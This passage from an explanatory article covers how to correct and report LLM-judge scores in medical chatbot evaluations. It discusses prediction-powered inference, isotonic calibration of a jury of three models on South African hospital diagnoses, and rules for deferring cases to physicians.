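The physicians' labels alone give an estimate of 10%. The corrected estimate is 2 points higher because the judge flagged 30% of all answers but only 28% of the sample, which is weak evidence that the sample contained a smaller share of bad answers than the full set. Because most of this judge's flags are false alarms, that evidence should count for less. PPI++, a refined version of the correction, multiplies the 2-point gap by a weight calculated from the labelled sample. If the judge caught 8 of the 10 bad answers in the sample, the weight is about 0.26, and the corrected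 rate is 10 + 0.26 × 2 = 10.5%.

The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for this example.

| Method | Estimated share of bad answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 30% | 29–31% |
| Physicians' 100 labels alone | 10% | 4–16% |
| Rate correction | 13% | 0–28% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12% | 3–21% |
| PPI++ | 10.5% | 5–16% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval reflects only the chance variation in which answers were scored and leaves out the judge's errors. A valid interval must also include the uncertainty from the labelled sample, which is usually much larger.

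Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the table's ranking of the three corrections holds generally for large samples and yes/no verdicts. Under these conditions, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the rate correction, and PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

### Is the judge worth using at all?

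In the table, two of the three corrections are less precise than the physicians' labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the rate correction does better than those labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the correction helps only when between 17% and 83% of answers are bad. If 2% are bad, both would have to be about 0.98 for it to help. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to help.

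With enough labels, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone, but it may be hardly any better. The effective number of labels is approximately

m ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − m ÷ N))

where m is the number of labelled answers, N the total number of answers, and ρ the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. In the example above, ρ² is about 0.15, so 100 labels do the work of 117. The Mayo Clinic judge that Collaco and colleagues tested was much better. Its sensitivity and specificity imply a ρ² of about 0.7, so 100 labels from that study's 1,285 exchanges would do the work of about 280.

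Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each physician label is worth about one and a half labels without the judge, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. In the paper's simulations of yes/no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Several judges discussed earlier would fall short on omissions or harm, so a team estimating an average for either property may do better to drop the judge and analyse only the physicians' labels.

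### Comparing two models

The rate correction's one real advantage is that the labelled sample can contain a different share of bad answers than ordinary use does. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and physicians test it on a sample in which half the answers are bad. The judge flags 50% of that sample, which matches the physicians' rate, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. In ordinary use, where 2% of answers are bad, the judge flags 11.6%. Prediction-powered inference would leave that figure unchanged, while the rate correction would reduce it to 2%.

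Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the rate correction when the two sets of answers differ in this way. It works only if the judge's chance of catching a bad answer is the same in both sets, and so is its chance of flagging a good one. That assumption often fails when the answers come from different models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed with exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

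| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rate correction, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rate correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma outperformed Qwen in biology, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, which was worse than not correcting them. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, and its interval excludes the true value. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, evaluators should weaken their claim instead of looking for a better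 formula.

The maths result is in some ways more worrying because the judge's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two models, so a researcher could have thought it safe to use the same judge error rates for both. Doing so gave Qwen a statistically significant lead when the models were practically tied. A comparison of two medical chatbots therefore needs labelled answers from both.

### Which answers to label, and how many

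For prediction-powered inference, physicians should label a random sample of the answers being scored. If they label only the answers that look suspicious, the judge's errors on that sample won't represent its errors elsewhere. Arawjo recommends labelling every model's answer to each sampled question when several models answer the same questions.

As in any test of a judge, developers must not improve the judge's prompt using the same labels they use to correct its score, or the correction will be too small. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking, which means reworking an analysis until it gives a significant result.

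The correction is needed even when a judge agrees well with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge that agrees closely with humans has little random error, so even a small consistent bias can look statistically significant.

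A bias can also hide a real difference. In another demonstration, with artificial data, a judge that was biased towards long answers scored two versions of an AI interview coach on 60 practice sessions. Its scores showed no difference between the original and a version with plainer, shorter answers. Its ICC with the human labels was 0.83, which most researchers would find reassuring. After a correction based on 15 labelled sessions, the plainer version scored 1.43 points higher on a 25-point scale (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5.

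Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model and treats 15 as the minimum. That may be enough to correct an average score, but it is far too few for rare harms. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none, and such a sample can't show which harmful answers the judge misses. Complete agreement on 30 answers also doesn't rule out a sizable error rate, because a judge that is wrong 9% of the time would achieve it in about one sample out of 17.

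### What evaluators should report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any statistics. Official guidance is beginning to address automated grading. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, written for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework for estimating a judge's reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

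The checklists by Arawjo and Fiedler are more specific. Together they ask evaluators to report:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- how they chose the labelled answers, who labelled them and how well those people agreed
- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method
- a confidence interval, with an explanation of which sources of uncertainty it covers
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each answering model separately.

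For medical use, the raw score should appear beside the corrected one. A reader who knows that the reported rate of unsafe answers fell from 30% to 12% after correction will want to see the labels used to make the correction.

### A jury in South African hospitals

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) corrected a jury's scores using diagnoses of real patients. The cases came from South African public hospitals and included admission records, laboratory results and scans. For each of 300 cases, a primary panel of two internal medicine physicians or two paediatricians agreed on its own diagnosis. The panels then scored 330 other diagnoses of these patients, 300 by language models and 30 by ward doctors.

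Each diagnosis received up to four scores from 1 to 5, for the diagnosis itself, the list of alternatives considered (the differential diagnosis), the reasoning and patient safety. The jury consisted of three models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and its score was the average of their scores. The judges' prompt included the primary panel's diagnosis and reasoning, so they didn't have to diagnose the patient themselves. The results therefore don't show how the jury would perform in routine use, where no expert has yet diagnosed the patient.

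Other expert panels re-scored 30 of the language models' diagnoses with the same information as the judges.

| | Jury: points below the primary panel | Re-scoring physicians: points below | Jury: rank correlation with the primary panel | Re-scoring physicians: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
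| Safety | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury was about a point stricter than the primary panel but ranked the diagnoses in a fairly similar order. Its ranking matched the panel's more closely than the re-scoring physicians' did, although the physicians' correlation on safety is based on only 30 diagnoses and has a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.59. The team also found no clear self-preference, as judges scored diagnoses from their own developer's models at most 0.04 points higher on average.

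To correct the jury's strictness, the team used isotonic regression, which converts each judge's score into the score the panel would typically give. It assumes only that a higher score from the judge should never mean a lower one from the panel. It works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Group the labelled diagnoses by the judge's safety score and calculate the panel's average score in each group. Suppose the averages for judge scores of 1 to 5 are 2.0, 3.2, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.6.
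2. Look for places where the averages fall. Here the average drops from 3.2 to 3.0 between judge scores of 2 and 3.
3. Merge those groups. If they are the same size, both get an average of 3.1.
4. Replace the judge's scores with these averages. A 1 becomes 2.0, a 2 or 3 becomes 3.1, a 4 becomes 4.1 and a 5 becomes 4.6.

Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each combination of judge and score type, 12 in all, then averaged the three judges' corrected scores. They checked the method five times, each time fitting the curves to four fifths of the diagnoses and testing them on the rest.

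The correction removed the average gap between the jury's scores and the panel's. The root mean squared error for safety fell from 1.7 points to 1.3, which is still large on a five-point scale. The rank correlation stayed at about 0.5, because the method changes the level of the scores and hardly affects their order. If the Pearson correlation was also about 0.5, giving every diagnosis the panel's average safety score would have produced an error of about 1.5, not much worse than the corrected jury's. The corrected jury is therefore much better suited to comparing averages than to deciding whether a particular diagnosis is safe.

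The averages also need some caution, because the team applied the curves to about 2,700 further diagnoses from ten language models, four of which had no diagnoses in the labelled sample. If the jury treated those four differently, as Fiedler's judge did with Gemma and Qwen, the correction would be wrong for them. The curves also combine adults and children, so they can't adjust for a jury that is stricter with one group.

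### Severe errors in the South African study

Rouillard and colleagues define a severe-risk error as a safety score at least 3 points higher than the primary panel's, on a diagnosis the panel scored 1 or 2. The jury made this error on 4.2% of these dangerous diagnoses, and the re-scoring physicians made it on 16.7%. Rouillard and colleagues estimate a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower than the physicians'.

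The physicians' figure is based on at most two errors. The published rates are consistent with 4 errors in 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury and 2 in 12 for the physicians. With those counts, the 95% intervals are about 2% to 10% for the jury and 5% to 45% for the physicians. In one of the two cases, the primary panel had noticed problems with a scan report, which affected its diagnosis and scores. The re-scoring physicians never saw the full case.

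The definition of a severe-risk error also favours strict raters, because it requires a safety score of at least 4. The jury scored safety almost a point lower than the panel on average, and a judge that gave every diagnosis a 1 would make no severe-risk errors. The 4.2% rate comes from the jury's uncorrected scores. The paper gives no rate for the corrected scores, which are higher on average, so a hospital can't assume that a single version of the jury has both the accurate averages and the low rate of severe errors.

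Some of the jury's errors arguably came from missing information or from mistakes by the panel. In one case, the panel considered a stroke diagnosis risky because the patient was young, but the judges' prompt didn't include the patient's age. In another, the panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although it listed tuberculosis.

### Which cases to send to a physician

A corrected average doesn't help with an individual patient, so the system also needs a rule for deferral, where the judge passes a case to a human instead of giving a verdict. The simplest rule is to let the judge defer when it is unsure. This is unlikely to be enough, since the best judges in the MedQADE study never declined to grade an answer.

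Deferring to a physician whenever several judges disagree is better, but it misses the errors they share. At least one judge in the South African jury made a severe-risk error on eight diagnoses, and a majority made it on five of these. If the judges had made mistakes independently at the same rates, a majority would have been wrong on fewer than one diagnosis. The reported rates also imply that all three judges were wrong on two of the eight, so a rule based on disagreement would have missed those two.

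Agreement among similar judges is weak evidence because they can share errors like these. Adding more judges could not have taken the young stroke patient's age into account. A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different source, such as a check against the patient's medication list or a doctor's independent diagnosis.

Rouillard and colleagues similarly had the jury compare language models' diagnoses with the ward doctors', and chose many of the cases for panel review because all the models scored poorly. A low score could mean that either the models or the ward doctors were wrong. The primary panels disagreed with the ward in 137 of the 300 cases they reviewed, and more often when the jury's safety score was low. This suggests that disagreement between the models and the ward can help physicians choose which cases to review, though the study doesn't report how many wrong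 ward diagnoses the method missed.

A physician should review some cases whatever the judge's verdict. Cases involving emergency symptoms, very young patients or high-risk drugs are sensible candidates, because a missed error could do serious harm.

Physicians also need to read some of the answers that the judge passed, because they can't find the bad answers it missed by reading only the flagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers, and physicians find that 200 of these are bad. They also read a random 5% of the 9,500 unflagged answers and find 5 bad ones among 475. Each answer in the sample represents 20 unflagged answers, so the judge missed about 100 bad answers.

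| | Reading only flagged answers | Adding the random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated bad answers | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |
| Estimated sensitivity | 100% | 67% |

The second estimate is still rough, because 5 bad answers in such a sample are compatible with anywhere from about 30 to 230 missed ones. Evaluators who choose cases this way must weight them when calculating the average, as in this example. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions of prediction-powered inference that remain valid when earlier results influence which cases get labels.

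### When to test the judge again

A correction applies to a particular judge, answering model and group of patients. Whether physicians have to label new answers depends on which of these has changed.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing labelled answers |
| The answering model or its prompt | Label a sample of the new answers |
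| The patients, their language or the type of question | Label a sample from the new group |
| Only the share of bad answers | Keep the measured sensitivity and specificity, but take a new sample for prediction-powered inference |
| Medical guidance | Have physicians review the old labels, since some may now be wrong |

Replacing the judge takes the least work of any change because, as Fiedler points out, the physicians' labels remain valid. But the hospital needs to know that the judge has changed, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. It is therefore worth regularly rerunning the judge on a fixed set of labelled answers. This will reveal a change in the judge but not in the chatbot, whose new answers aren't in the set.

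An update to the chatbot takes more work to check. Even if the chatbot's answers improve on average, its remaining errors may be harder for the judge to recognise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, evaluators need about 200 bad answers from each version of the chatbot. If 2% of answers are bad, they must read about 10,000 randomly chosen answers from each version to find that many. Hospitals are unlikely to do this for every update, so they will have to rely mainly on enriched samples.
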